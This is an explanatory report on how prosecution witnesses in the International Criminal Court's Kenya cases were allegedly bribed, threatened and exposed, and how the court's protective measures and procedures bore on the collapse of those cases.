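# Witness intimidation and the collapse of the International Criminal Court's Kenya cases

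## The violence, the court and the two Kenya cases

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Between 2010 and 2016, its prosecutors pursued six prominent Kenyans over the violence that killed more than a thousand people after Kenya's general election of December 2007. They won no convictions. Judges declined to send two to trial, prosecutors withdrew charges against two others, and in April 2016 a majority of the trial judges ended the case against the remaining two before the defence had to present its case.

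By then many prosecution witnesses had withdrawn or had taken back what they first told investigators. In the Ruto and Sang case, the last to end, at least 16 of the original 42 witnesses dropped out, according to prosecution figures reported by Human Rights Watch (2016). Most cited threats, intimidation or fear of reprisals. Prosecutors blamed witness interference, meaning bribing, threatening, exposing or pressuring witnesses or their families. Defence lawyers argued that the evidence itself was weak. ICC judges issued arrest warrants for three Kenyans suspected of corrupting witnesses, but no court has convicted anyone of interference in these cases.

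### The violence of 2007–08

Kenyans voted on 27 December 2007. Three days later the Electoral Commission declared that the incumbent president, Mwai Kibaki of the Party of National Unity (PNU), had beaten Raila Odinga of the Orange Democratic Movement (ODM). Many Kenyans believed the result was fraudulent, and protests and riots broke out across the country. Police responded with heavy force. Human Rights Watch, which studied the aftermath in 2011, cited an estimated 962 police shootings, 405 of them fatal.

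Civilians also attacked one another, along party lines that largely followed ethnic ones. In the Rift Valley, ODM supporters killed hundreds of Kikuyu, Kisii and others they took for PNU voters. At Kiambaa, near Eldoret, attackers burned a church, killing at least 28 Kikuyu. Human Rights Watch found that in some cases local politicians coordinated and funded Kalenjin militias, and that a popular radio show named places to attack. In the last week of January 2008, PNU supporters retaliated around Nakuru and Naivasha, mainly against Luo, Luhya and Kalenjin residents. The attackers allegedly included the Mungiki, a Kikuyu militia and criminal gang that the government had banned in 2002. These reprisals allegedly killed more than 200 people.

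An official inquiry, the Waki Commission, counted 1,133 deaths up to the end of February 2008. Estimates of displacement vary much more than estimates of deaths. According to the ICC overview of the Kenya investigation, the Prosecutor cited about 350,000 displaced people, over 900 documented acts of rape and sexual violence, and over 3,500 serious injuries. Human Rights Watch puts the number of displaced people at 663,921 or more. Fatal police shootings amount to more than a third of the Waki Commission's death toll, but the charges that ICC judges later confirmed covered none of them.

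Groups affiliated with the then ruling party had already attacked suspected opposition supporters in the Rift Valley around the 1992 and 1997 elections. A parliamentary committee named several dozen politicians and officials who had organised and funded the attacks of the early 1990s, but none of them was ever tried for it.

### The tribunal that Kenya did not create

Kofi Annan, the former United Nations Secretary-General, led the mediation that ended most of the fighting. Under a power-sharing agreement of 28 February 2008, Kibaki remained president and Odinga became prime minister. The agreement also created the Waki Commission, chaired by the Kenyan appeal judge Philip Waki. Both sides were now in government, so any serious prosecution would reach people close to one or the other.

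The commission's report of October 2008 called for a special tribunal of Kenyan and international judges. The commission also gave Annan's mediation panel a list of suspects with supporting evidence, to pass to the ICC Prosecutor if Kenya failed to set up the tribunal. The ICC's *Request for authorisation of an investigation pursuant to Article 15* (2009) describes what followed. Kibaki and Odinga agreed in December 2008 to create the tribunal, but on 12 February 2009 parliament rejected the constitutional amendment the tribunal needed. In July a Kenyan delegation promised the Prosecutor, Luis Moreno Ocampo, a report by the end of September on how Kenya would prosecute the organisers. Failing that, Kenya would itself refer the matter to the ICC. Annan gave the Prosecutor the sealed list a few days later.

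Kenya did neither. The cabinet rejected a tribunal on 30 July, and a last bill stalled in November, when only 18 of 222 members of parliament attended a scheduled debate. Some opponents of the tribunal had argued that politicians would interfere with a local court and that The Hague was safer. Human Rights Watch pointed out that some of the same members later called for Kenya to leave the ICC.

Moreno Ocampo asked the judges for permission to investigate on 26 November 2009, and they granted it on 31 March 2010 by two votes to one. This was the first time an ICC prosecutor had acted on his own initiative. All earlier investigations had begun with a referral from a state or the UN Security Council. The majority found a reasonable basis to believe that crimes against humanity had occurred (ICC 2010). Judge Hans-Peter Kaul dissented. He read the law as requiring a policy adopted by a state or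 state-like organisation, and he saw no such policy behind the Kenyan violence. He regarded the killings as grave crimes for Kenyan courts to try.

Those courts offered little, and people with information had reason to be afraid. Human Rights Watch found that Kenya still had no working witness protection programme in 2011. Bernard Kiriinya, a police whistleblower who had told the national human rights commission about police death squads, had been killed in October 2008, and nobody had been prosecuted for it.

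### How the ICC works

Kenya ratified the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, in March 2005. States that join accept the court's jurisdiction over crimes committed on their territory or by their nationals, and they must cooperate with it. The ICC may take a case only where a country is unwilling or unable to prosecute genuinely.

Three of the court's organs matter here. The Office of the Prosecutor (the Prosecution) investigates and brings cases, independently of the judges. It must look for and disclose evidence that favours the suspect as well as evidence against. The judges sit in pre-trial, trial and appeals divisions, so the judges who send a case to trial do not also try it. The Registry, the court's neutral administration, runs witness protection through a section then called the Victims and Witnesses Unit. The investigators who persuade witnesses to talk therefore do not run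 the programme that protects those witnesses.

The standard of proof rises as a case moves through the court. To open an investigation on his own initiative, the Prosecutor needs a "reasonable basis to believe" that crimes within the court's jurisdiction took place. The Prosecution then asks pre-trial judges for an arrest warrant against a suspect or, if the suspect is likely to come voluntarily, a summons to appear. For the Kenyan summonses, the judges required "reasonable grounds to believe" that the suspects were responsible. At the confirmation of charges hearing, the defence may challenge the evidence, and the judges decide whether there are "substantial grounds to believe" the charges. If they confirm the charges, the suspect becomes an accused and goes to trial, where the Prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Either side may appeal against the verdict. Confirmation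 in the Kenya cases therefore meant that the evidence justified a trial, which requires less than a conviction.

The court has no police force. It depends on states to arrest suspects, hand them over and freeze their assets, according to the ICC guide to its procedures. It does not try people in their absence. An investigator who wants a bank record from Nairobi or a suspect arrested in Eldoret has to go through the Kenyan authorities.

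### Six suspects, two cases

In December 2010 Moreno Ocampo named six people he held most responsible for the violence. The judges issued summonses on 8 March 2011, and all six appeared voluntarily in The Hague a month later. The Prosecution had divided them into two cases, one for each side.

The first case concerned the attacks on perceived PNU supporters, mainly Kikuyu, Kamba and Kisii people, in and around Eldoret, Turbo, Kapsabet and Nandi Hills. The suspects were William Ruto and Henry Kosgey, both ODM politicians and former ministers, and Joshua arap Sang, a broadcaster at the radio station Kass FM. In an ICC background note, the Prosecution alleged that the three had built a network at meetings and events during the year before the election and used it to plan the attacks.

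The second case concerned the reprisals in Nakuru and Naivasha. Its suspects, all from the government side, were Uhuru Kenyatta, a deputy prime minister; Francis Muthaura, the head of the civil service; and Mohammed Hussein Ali, who had been police commissioner during the reprisals. The Prosecution alleged that Kenyatta and Muthaura had enlisted the Mungiki to carry out the attacks, and that Muthaura and Ali had made sure the police did not intervene.

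On 23 January 2012 the judges, again with Kaul dissenting, confirmed the charges against Ruto, Sang, Muthaura and Kenyatta, but not those against Kosgey and Ali. In Ali's case, according to the ICC's (2012) summary, the evidence did not give substantial grounds to believe that the police had taken part in the attacks. The presiding judge, Ekaterina Trendafilova, stressed that the chamber was not ruling on anyone's guilt.

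The four accused had come to court under summonses, and the confirmation decision let them remain free as long as they kept to the conditions, which prohibited inciting violence. The decision did not bar them from standing for office, and JusticeInfo's *ICC Commits Kenyan Electoral Candidates for Trial* (2012) reported on the day of the decision that Kenyatta and Ruto both intended to run for president.

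Kenyatta and Ruto, who were accused of organising violence against each other's supporters, ran on a joint ticket and won the election of 4 March 2013, with Kenyatta as president and Ruto as his deputy. The Coalition for the ICC, a network of civil society groups, recorded accusations that they used the prosecutions in their campaign to present the court as a Western project. Their government then lobbied the Security Council and the African Union against the cases. In November 2013 the court's member states, under pressure from Kenya, changed the rules so that judges could excuse an accused with "extraordinary public duties at the highest national level" from attending trial.

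After the election, Kenya's two highest officials were the Prosecution's own defendants, yet the Prosecution needed their government to provide documents, access and witness protection.

### Why the cases rested on insiders

The Prosecution charged both Ruto and Kenyatta as indirect co-perpetrators, people who commit a crime jointly with others and through an organisation that they control. It did not set out to prove that either man had personally killed anyone. Survivors can describe an attack and sometimes recognise the attackers, but they can seldom tell a court who called a meeting weeks earlier, who paid, or who gave the order. For that evidence, the Prosecution needed insider witnesses, people who took part in the group under investigation or were close to it. *What matters for assessing insider witnesses*, an experimental study, notes that such witnesses have been especially prominent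 in international trials, which tend to concentrate on the leaders of complex organisations.

Insider witnesses are hard to use even when nobody interferes with them. Many have reason to play down their own part in the crimes, hold a grudge or have something to gain. *Insider witnesses remain crucial for international criminal justice* (2021), from the Dutch crime research institute NSCR, reports on a study of all 93 trial judgments that the ICC and the tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia delivered between 1996 and 2019. At the ICC, judges dismissed the testimony of half of the insiders. Few of the 93 judgments came from the ICC, and neither Kenya case produced one, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a prosecutor with a handful of insiders should expect judges to reject the testimony of some of them. The judges in the study gave particular weight to corroboration,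 contradiction by other evidence and inconsistency with earlier statements. A recantation, in which a witness withdraws an earlier statement as false, is the most damaging inconsistency, because the first account remains open to attack even if the witness later returns to it.

The January 2012 decision on Kosgey had already shown that the more a case depends on one insider, the harder it is to hide that person's identity and still hold a fair hearing. The Prosecution relied on a single anonymous witness for Kosgey's alleged role in the network, and the judges found that witness insufficiently corroborated. They also held that redacting the dates of certain meetings he had allegedly attended had harmed his defence. Such redactions help to protect a witness's identity, but an accused who does not know when a meeting took place cannot easily show that he was somewhere else.

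The ICC's way of hearing evidence further exposed witnesses. Its rules favour testimony in person, and the International Bar Association's *Witnesses before the International Criminal Court* (2013) found that the court relied heavily on witnesses who travelled to The Hague. The association listed interference and bribery among the risks and urged more use of forensic and electronic evidence. The Kenyan insiders came from the accused men's political and ethnic networks, where many people could work out who was likely to be talking.

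### The accused and the outcomes

None of the six original suspects was acquitted. When judges decline to confirm charges, the Prosecution may return with more evidence. In *Statement of the Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, Fatou Bensouda*, Bensouda (2014) withdrew the Kenyatta charges without prejudice to a new case. The judges who ended the trial of Ruto and Sang vacated the charges, and the ICC's *Decision on Defence Applications for Judgments of Acquittal* (2016) expressly allows the Prosecution to bring them again.

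A revival of the collapsed cases looks unlikely. On 27 November 2023, the deputy prosecutor closed the investigation phase and ruled out cases against further people in *Statement of ICC Deputy Prosecutor, Nazhat Shameem Khan*. She made the decision in place of the Prosecutor, Karim Khan, who had been Ruto's defence counsel and had recused himself from all Kenya cases. Two cases remain open over offences against the administration of justice under Article 70 of the Rome Statute, such as corruptly influencing a witness.

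| Person | Case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Henry Kosgey | Attacks on perceived PNU supporters | Judges declined to confirm charges, 23 January 2012 |
| Mohammed Hussein Ali | Reprisals against perceived ODM supporters | Judges declined to confirm charges, 23 January 2012 |
| Francis Muthaura | Reprisals against perceived ODM supporters | Judges confirmed charges, 23 January 2012; Prosecution withdrew them, March 2013 |
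| Uhuru Kenyatta | Reprisals against perceived ODM supporters | Judges confirmed charges, 23 January 2012; Prosecution withdrew them, 5 December 2014; judges formally ended the case, 13 March 2015 |
| William Ruto | Attacks on perceived PNU supporters | Judges confirmed charges, 23 January 2012; trial opened, 10 September 2013; judges vacated charges, 5 April 2016 |
| Joshua arap Sang | Attacks on perceived PNU supporters | Same dates and outcome as Ruto |
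| Walter Barasa | Article 70 | Judges issued warrant, 2 August 2013; still at large |
| Paul Gicheru | Article 70 | Judges issued warrant, 10 March 2015; he surrendered, 2 November 2020; trial opened, 15 February 2022; judges ended the case after his death, 14 October 2022 |
| Philip Kipkoech Bett | Article 70 | Judges issued warrant, 10 March 2015; still at large |

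## How prosecution witnesses were found, bribed and threatened

The fullest public account of interference with the Ruto and Sang witnesses comes from the case against Paul Gicheru, a lawyer in Eldoret. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Document Containing the Charges* (2021) accuses him of corruptly influencing eight witnesses or potential witnesses as part of an organised plan. Under Article 70 of the Rome Statute, this is an offence even if the witness refuses the money and testifies truthfully. The article also protects people who have, or seem to have, relevant information, even if neither side has contacted them.

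Judge Reine Alapini-Gansou sent the charges to trial on 15 July 2021. In the International Criminal Court's *Decision on the confirmation of charges against Paul Gicheru* (2021), she described many of the alleged facts as established, but only to the standard of "substantial grounds to believe". She decided on paper, without hearing the witnesses, and noted that any view of their credibility at that stage was "necessarily presumptive".

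Gicheru died before the court ruled on whether he was guilty. Eight prosecution witnesses had testified at his trial in 2022 and the court had accepted 735 items of evidence, according to the ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Prosecution's Closing Brief* (2022). He had pleaded not guilty and chose not to present oral testimony. Kenyatta, Ruto and Sang denied the charges against them. Ruto also denied any part in interfering with witnesses, and the ICC never charged him with it.

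### The alleged organisation

The ICC Office of the Prosecutor alleged that the plan existed by April 2013 and lasted until at least 10 September 2015, when the Prosecution closed its case against Ruto and Sang. The aim was to stop witnesses from testifying, or to make them and the Prosecution look dishonest. The inducements included cash, land, houses, vehicles, school fees and jobs, and came with threats.

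Prosecutors divided the participants into "managers" and "intermediaries". The managers decided which witnesses to approach, negotiated the price, found the money and threatened people who did not cooperate. Gicheru allegedly led the operation from his law office in central Eldoret. Prosecutors named three other managers: a businessman, the chairman of a constituency development fund and a member of parliament. Prosecutors described all three as associates or allies of Ruto. The court has announced no charges against them.

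The intermediaries found witnesses and brought them to the managers. ICC investigators also use the word "intermediary" for local people who help them contact witnesses, and some of the alleged recruiters had done this work. Walter Barasa, a journalist, had been an intermediary for the Prosecution. Philip Kipkoech Bett, a human rights worker, had at first passed on information about attempts to interfere with witnesses. Meshack Yebei, another human rights worker, had introduced a witness to the Prosecution and given it a statement himself. These men knew who was talking to the court because they, or their friends, had helped to arrange it.

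Prosecutors alleged that the scheme ran to benefit Ruto and in coordination with him. Much of the public evidence for this consists of what participants told one another. For example, the International Criminal Court judge accepted that Gicheru told one witness that Ruto had authorised the payments and wanted the witness to identify others. That finding covers only what Gicheru said, and a man negotiating a bribe has reasons to invoke a powerful friend. Prosecutors also found a contact for Ruto in Gicheru's phone, under the initials "H.E.", and an alumni magazine that listed both men as prominent former pupils of the same school. These items show that the two men knew each other, but not that Ruto told anyone to pay a bribe.

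### Finding the witnesses

Recruiters first had to know who the witnesses were. The Prosecution must give the defence its witnesses' names before trial, and on 18 February 2013 it disclosed the identity of witness P-0397 to the lawyers for Ruto and Sang. Recruiters first approached him two months later. The timing suggests a leak from the defence side but does not prove one. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor alleged that organised efforts to identify witnesses had begun as early as 2009, well before disclosure. It also alleged that Gicheru and the others took care to hide their activities from Ruto's lead counsel.

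Witnesses could also be reached through people they knew. Bett and Yebei had been neighbours and childhood friends, and several of the witnesses knew one another. A witness who had accepted money could name others. The judge accepted that Gicheru asked two witnesses, P-0397 and P-0516, whether they knew anyone else who was cooperating with the court.

By 2013, many of the witnesses who could link the accused to the violence had moved elsewhere for their safety, so knowing a witness's name was not enough to reach them. According to prosecutors, the intermediaries telephoned witnesses they already knew and persuaded them to leave their protected locations for a meeting. Relocation protects a witness less well from a friend whose calls they still answer than from a stranger searching for their address.

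### The case of P-0397

In 2012, P-0397 gave the Prosecution evidence about meetings before the 2007 election at which Ruto had allegedly incited violence. In January 2014, he told investigators what had happened since, and the International Criminal Court judge accepted his account.

On about 20 April 2013, visitors told P-0397 that a group working for Ruto was offering ICC witnesses money to withdraw. According to the Prosecution, he denied being a witness. He later compared the visitors to brokers, who identified witnesses for the group and were paid for it. About six days after the visit, he went with them to meet Gicheru, who told him privately that he had heard P-0397 was a witness and asked him to name his price. P-0397 asked for 10 million Kenyan shillings, about €90,522 at the time. They settled on 5 million (€45,261), to be paid in cash instalments.

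Gicheru paid 600,000 shillings to P-0397 the next day and warned him not to put the money in a bank, where the "ICC people" might detect it. P-0397 was afraid of robbery and deposited 500,000 anyway. On about 30 April Gicheru paid him another 400,000, which he also banked. The two payments came to 1 million shillings (€9,052), a fifth of the agreed sum, and P-0397 never received the rest.

On 9 May Gicheru introduced P-0397 to another lawyer, who prepared an affidavit in English. In it, P-0397 declared that he no longer intended to testify against any accused person before the ICC and wished to withdraw his testimony. The lawyer sent it to the Prosecution, which informed the trial judges on 14 May. Nineteen days passed between the first visit and the signature. An affidavit of this kind makes a bribed withdrawal look like the witness's free decision and does not mention the bribe.

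On 7 May, two days before P-0397 signed the affidavit, an informant warned Prosecution investigators that P-0397 was meeting a lawyer. Investigators telephoned P-0397 that day, and he denied that anyone had offered him money. Three days later he admitted that he had gone to a lawyer to withdraw, but he had already signed the affidavit. Investigators tried several times to meet him over the following months and failed.

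At a meeting on 7 December 2013, Gicheru accused P-0397 of still being in touch with the ICC and of trying to have him arrested. The judge accepted that Gicheru became aggressive and that P-0397 left believing he could be killed. P-0397 also told investigators that he had started receiving death threats that month. He had heard that Ruto's supporters were holding meetings where speakers urged people to target him for betraying secrets about Ruto.

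P-0397 contacted the Prosecution again in January 2014. On 16 January, at the investigators' request, he telephoned Gicheru's office number, and Gicheru called back from a different one. P-0397 complained that he had agreed to withdraw and had then been "chased away like a wild animal". He offered to return the money, and Gicheru told him to stop. According to the ICC Office of the Prosecutor, Gicheru did not deny the agreement or question the payment. The next day, in a recorded call, P-0397 reminded Yebei that Gicheru had promised him 5 million shillings and paid only 1 million, and Yebei did not deny it either. A failure to deny is weaker evidence than an admission, especially when the caller might be working with investigators, but unlike the account of the April meetings, it does not depend on P-0397's memory or honesty.

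P-0397's bank statement provides further, though imperfect, support. It shows the first deposit of 500,000 shillings. P-0397 described a second deposit of 400,000 shillings, but the charging document and the judge's decision both cite 500,000. Neither document explains the difference, which may be a copying error. Gicheru's lawyers argued that the money came from somewhere else and that neither the affidavit nor the investigators' reports connected their client with the withdrawal. The judge relied on P-0397's word that the money came from Gicheru.

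P-0397 moved because he was in danger, and investigators arranged to meet him on 10 March 2014. What happened next is redacted in the public versions of the court documents. The Prosecution could not call him in the Ruto and Sang trial, and he was not among the eight witnesses at Gicheru's trial. No defence lawyer has therefore cross-examined him about his account of bribery, which is the most detailed in the Kenya cases.

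### From witness to recruiter

Besides wanting P-0397's silence, Gicheru allegedly sent him in April or May 2013 to find P-0516, who had told the Prosecution about the organisation of the violence and Ruto's speeches. Prosecutors said that P-0397 was a better choice than Yebei because he got on better with P-0516. P-0397 told P-0516 that money was available and took him to Gicheru. The International Criminal Court judge accepted that Gicheru offered 800,000 shillings (€7,241) to P-0516 and paid him at least 500,000 (€4,526) over four or five meetings. P-0397 never received the fee he had been promised for the introduction.

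P-0516's evidence is much harder to rely on than P-0397's. At the Ruto and Sang trial in September 2014, he swore that he did not know a lawyer called Paul Gicheru and that nobody had offered or paid him money to withdraw. In a later interview he told investigators the opposite, after first lying to them again. The judge found that he had not been entirely forthright about his dealings with Gicheru. She relied on only parts of his account, mainly because other witnesses, including P-0397, supported them.

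P-0800's case shows that a witness targeted for bribery could quickly become a recruiter. In April 2013 he was helping the Prosecution, and warned investigators that "Ruto's people" had sent someone to find another witness, P-0613. That summer an intermediary took him to meet Gicheru in Nairobi. The judge accepted that Gicheru offered him between 1.5 and 2 million shillings (€13,408 to €18,104). At the same meeting, Gicheru asked him to contact another witness, P-0495, and gave him money for the journey. P-0800 later signed the last page of an affidavit without reading the document, because he feared the consequences of refusing. He broke off contact with the court for several months, resumed it in 2014, and described the interference under oath that November.

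Between April and September 2013, P-0516, P-0800, P-0495 and several others, some of them competing with one another, tried to persuade P-0613 to withdraw. She reported calls and text messages to the Prosecution as they came in. On 13 September, three days after the trial of Ruto and Sang opened, P-0495 met her and explained the terms: a verbal agreement, a cash payment and a meeting with a lawyer to prepare her withdrawal. He said the amount was negotiable and would depend on her "level in society", and that P-0800 had received 1.2 million shillings (€10,291). Like P-0397, she was told not to put the money in a bank. P-0495 also promised her government protection if she changed sides. She did not withdraw, and testified for the Prosecution in June 2014.

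Gicheru never met or spoke to P-0613. The judge connected him to the approaches through what the recruiters had told P-0613, including P-0495's assurance that Gicheru would "complete everything" for her. Gicheru's lawyers called this uncorroborated hearsay. The judge answered that P-0613's account was consistent, that other evidence partly supported it, and that it matched the approaches to the other witnesses. That was a reasonable basis for holding a trial, but it is much less certain that it could have supported a conviction, since Gicheru's role in this incident depended heavily on what other people said about him.

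P-0495 gave a very different account when he testified in September 2014. He said that the Prosecution had prepared his original statement, offered him incentives to sign it, and scripted a conversation with P-0800 that seemed to incriminate him. The judge in the Gicheru case found this implausible. Even Ruto's lawyers had told the trial judges that they did not believe what P-0495 said about the Prosecution's staff.

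The witnesses in these incidents support one another's accounts, but their agreement counts for less than agreement between strangers would. They met, talked on the telephone, compared payments and recruited each other, and several lied to investigators or to the court. The judge assessed each statement separately, since a witness who lied while being pressured or paid might tell the truth afterwards. She also had bank records, affidavits, messages and recordings to check their statements against. The Ruto and Sang trial judges had already found, in August 2015, that P-0495 and P-0516 had been subject to interference.

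### Threats

Bribes and threats are hard to separate in these accounts. P-0516 said that he and P-0397 could not refuse Gicheru's money because otherwise "these people might come after [them]". He eventually stopped collecting it because the visits were becoming dangerous, although Gicheru still owed him part of the sum. A witness who takes a bribe under these conditions may be acting out of greed, fear or both. Taking it also makes him easier to threaten, since he can hardly go to the authorities without admitting what he has done.

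The ICC Office of the Prosecutor alleged that a man threatened P-0341, whom it treated as a potential witness, three days after P-0341 returned from meeting investigators. The man allegedly said that Ruto had sent him, and told P-0341 that his journey was known and that the government was tracking his phone. The public documents do not confirm the phone tracking, but somebody had evidently learned of the confidential meeting, and P-0341 had no way to check how.

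Prosecutors and human rights groups also reported pressure on witnesses' relatives. The public versions of the Gicheru documents contain little about this because they omit family details that could identify a protected witness. A witness who moves abroad usually leaves parents, siblings and in-laws behind, often among supporters of the accused. Anyone who wants to pressure the witness can do so through these relatives without knowing where the witness lives.

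### How many witnesses were affected

At least 16 of the original 42 prosecution witnesses in the Ruto and Sang case withdrew, and these withdrawals overlap only partly with the eight incidents in the Gicheru case. The table gives the sums that the ICC judge accepted or that P-0495 mentioned to others. For P-0536, P-0341 and P-0274, it gives the Office of the Prosecutor's general allegations.

| Witness | Alleged inducement or threat | What the witness did |
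|---|---|---|
| P-0397 | Agreed on 5 million shillings (€45,261); received 1 million (€9,052) | Withdrew in May 2013 and never testified |
| P-0516 | Offered 800,000 (€7,241); received at least 500,000 (€4,526) | Withdrew, then testified in September 2014 and disowned his statement |
| P-0613 | Money and other benefits, amount negotiable | Refused, and testified in June 2014 |
| P-0800 | Offered 1.5 to 2 million (€13,408 to €18,104) | Broke off contact, then returned and testified in November 2014 |
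| P-0495 | Said he had received 2.2 million (€19,666), then that the agreed sum was 2.5 million (€22,348) | Testified in September 2014 and disowned his statement |
| P-0536 | Approached through intermediaries, without meeting Gicheru | Testified in September and October 2013 |
| P-0341 | Several cash payments, and threats | Potential witness |
| P-0274 | Offer of money from Gicheru in person, and threats | Potential witness |

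Three of the eight testified for the Prosecution despite the alleged interference, and prosecutors treated two others as potential witnesses. Convicting Gicheru on every count would have directly explained only a few of the 16 withdrawals. Prosecutors argued that his offences were part of a larger pattern, and one of the judges who ended the Ruto and Sang trial wrote of interference on "a disturbing scale". But no public document gives a proven cause for each of the 16 withdrawals.

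The court's own record of incidents involving witnesses also became less complete in 2013, when the Prosecution stopped filing regular reports to the judges. The trial judges had told it to report incidents only when it wanted protective measures or some other order. Fewer filings after that date therefore do not mean that there were fewer incidents.

Even less is public about interference in the Kenyatta case. When judges formally ended that case in March 2015, they noted that the court could still prosecute anyone who had interfered with its witnesses. But the court has issued warrants for only three men on such charges, all over witnesses in the Ruto and Sang case.

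### The public climate

Much of the pressure on witnesses came from people unconnected to Gicheru. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor reported that Kenyan support for the court faded after the suspects were named publicly. Politicians, news outlets and social media campaigns turned opinion against the ICC and anyone who seemed to be helping it. Hostility was strongest in the Rift Valley, where many people regarded suspected witnesses as traitors.

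During the violence of 2007–08, attackers had also targeted Kalenjin who supported the PNU and called them traitors. A Kalenjin witness against Ruto therefore had good reason to take the word "traitor" as a threat, even when no explicit threat came with it.

On 5 September 2013, five days before the Ruto and Sang trial opened, Kenya's National Assembly voted for a motion to leave the Rome Statute. Kenya remained a member of the court because the government never sent the required notification to the United Nations. Even if it had, the withdrawal would have taken effect a year later, and the existing cases would have continued. But for witnesses deciding whether to travel to The Hague that month, the motion was a public sign that most Kenyan legislators rejected the court they relied on for their safety. Soon afterwards, people published online what they claimed was the identity of the first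 trial witness.

This climate makes it hard to say why a particular witness withdrew. A witness could decide to stop cooperating because of what they read in the newspapers and heard from neighbours, without ever receiving a bribe or a direct threat. Intimidation, in the ordinary sense of the word, would still have caused the withdrawal, but prosecutors would have nobody to charge.

### The death of Meshack Yebei

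After Yebei gave his statement, the Prosecution asked the trial judges in 2013 to let it add him to its witness list. The judges refused once the Prosecution told them that he might be involved in witness interference. The Prosecution later alleged that he had brought P-0397 to Gicheru and then helped to recruit P-0516. Ruto's lawyers said that Yebei was one of their own witnesses.

Yebei disappeared in late December 2014, and the authorities later identified his body. Ruto's defence said it had lost an important witness. The Prosecution had wanted Yebei arrested along with Gicheru and Bett, but dropped its request for a warrant against him after his death was confirmed.

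No court has established who killed him or why, and the competing descriptions of his role do not settle this. He could have testified about who had organised and paid for the approaches to P-0397 and P-0516 if the Prosecution was right about him, or disputed its account of them if it was wrong.

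## What the court's protective measures could and could not do

Recruiters reached the Ruto and Sang witnesses through friends and former intermediaries, often after the witnesses had moved for their safety. The ICC had protective measures against many of these dangers, from discreet telephone calls to resettling a family abroad. All of these measures are subject to Article 68 of the Rome Statute, which obliges the court to protect the safety, well-being, dignity and privacy of witnesses without prejudicing the rights of the accused or a fair trial. People on trial must be able to answer the evidence against them, so they have to learn who is giving it. The court can therefore keep a witness's identity from the accused only temporarily, although it can withhold the name from the public indefinitely.

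### Who decides

Article 68 requires the court as a whole to protect witnesses, and the Prosecutor to do so particularly during investigations and prosecutions. Article 43(6) says the Registry's Victims and Witnesses Unit "shall provide" protection in consultation with the Prosecution, while Article 68(4) says the same unit "may advise". Eikel (2012), in *Witness Protection Measures at the International Criminal Court*, traced this contradiction to the 1998 Rome conference that adopted the treaty. Delegates noticed it, and on 7 July the chairman of the main committee asked the drafting committee to reconcile the articles, but the final text still conflicts. Eikel worked for the Prosecution and favoured a broad role for it, but readers can check the conflicting wording in the treaty itself.

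Under Rule 87 of the ICC's *Rules of Procedure and Evidence*, judges may order protective measures on their own initiative or at the request of the Prosecution, the defence or a witness. They consult the Victims and Witnesses Unit where appropriate and try to obtain the witness's consent. The other side must have a chance to respond, so the Prosecution cannot obtain these measures without the defence knowing. Rule 88 adds special measures for traumatised and vulnerable people, such as letting a psychologist or relative sit with a witness during testimony.

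| Measure | Main legal basis | Who decides | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discreet contact | Articles 54(3)(f) and 68(1) | Prosecution, for its own witnesses | Neighbours or associates noticing contact with the court |
| Redactions and delayed disclosure | Article 68(5); Rules 76 and 81(4) | Judges, at the Prosecution's request | Early identification by the defence |
| Pseudonyms, face and voice distortion | Article 68(2); Rule 87 | Judges | Identification by the public and press |
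| Closed sessions | Article 68(2); Rule 87 | Judges | Identification through the content of testimony |
| Special measures | Rule 88 | Judges | Distress and harassment in court |
| Emergency response | Article 43(6); Rule 17 | Registry | An imminent attack |
| Relocation | Article 43(6); Rules 16 and 17 | Registry, with judges settling disputes | A lasting threat at home |

Judges need to know what is happening to witnesses if they are to act on their own initiative. The trial judges learned less after their 2013 instruction to stop reporting on witness security except when asking for an order. The instruction can be defended, since regular reports would have put untested allegations before the judges trying the accused. But it left them relying on the Prosecution to recognise a pattern and ask for help.

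### Discreet contact

The unit said its system was founded on "good practices" that hide a witness's dealings with the court from the community, potential threats and the public. Eikel noted that the unit gave no public examples. The Prosecution argued that such practices avoid creating or worsening a risk but do little to reduce an existing one.

The Prosecution's regulations require it to assess the threats in each area where it works and keep those assessments up to date. It also writes a separate risk assessment for each witness, covering earlier incidents, situations that could expose the witness and the measures already in place. Judges can ask to see these documents. In 2008, in a case from the Central African Republic, judges found that some of the assessments contained too few facts and ordered prosecutors to contact the witnesses again.

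In Kenya the danger often came from people who already knew who the witnesses were. Meeting witnesses discreetly could not hide them from a former intermediary who had helped to arrange the contact. Eikel found that protection for intermediaries themselves seemed to go no further than removing their names from documents. That made intermediaries safer from outsiders, but it did not protect witnesses from an intermediary who changed sides.

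External experts later reviewed the Prosecution's work on Kenya. They believed that everyone concerned had gravely underestimated the potential threats to witnesses and had been slow to act on them, according to International Justice Monitor's *Experts Say OTP Did Not Follow the Evidence in Collapsed Kenya Cases*.

### Redactions and delayed disclosure

Rule 76 requires prosecutors to give the defence the names and statements of the witnesses they intend to call, early enough for the defence to prepare. Judges may let prosecutors delay this disclosure or black out identifying details. In the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader and the first person the court tried, ICC appeals judges confirmed that prosecutors need permission even to withhold a name at the confirmation stage. Before granting it, judges must consider whether the request is exceptional and whether a less restrictive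 measure would be impossible or insufficient.

Article 68(5) allows stronger secrecy, but only before the trial begins. If disclosing evidence could gravely endanger witnesses or their families, the Prosecution may withhold it and submit a summary instead. Judges also give less weight to summaries and redacted statements. In Henry Kosgey's case, the Prosecution relied on one anonymous witness and failed to get the charges confirmed.

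This secrecy is temporary for good reason. Defence lawyers who do not know a witness's name cannot find out whether the witness was at the meeting he describes, has a grudge against the accused or told someone else a different story, which makes a false accusation much harder to expose. The Kenya cases show that this risk is real. Only one witness directly implicated Francis Muthaura, and the Prosecution dropped the charges after deciding that this witness was no longer credible.

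The ICC's (2017) list of decisions in the Ruto and Sang case shows that the secrecy around witnesses' identities was ending. In January and February 2013, the trial judges ruled on a series of requests to delay disclosing those identities. A decision on three witnesses, including P-0397, is dated 6 February, twelve days before the Prosecution gave his name to the defence.

The judges also wanted to know how safe P-0495, P-0534 and P-0536 were before deciding when to disclose their names. They issued an order about the Victims and Witnesses Unit's assessment on 13 February, and within a week they were considering the unit's request for more time. Their decision on disclosing the identities is dated 6 March, but in May they were still considering a renewed request to delay disclosing P-0534's identity. These delays gave the Registry extra weeks to prepare, but according to prosecutors, efforts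 to identify witnesses had by then gone on for years.

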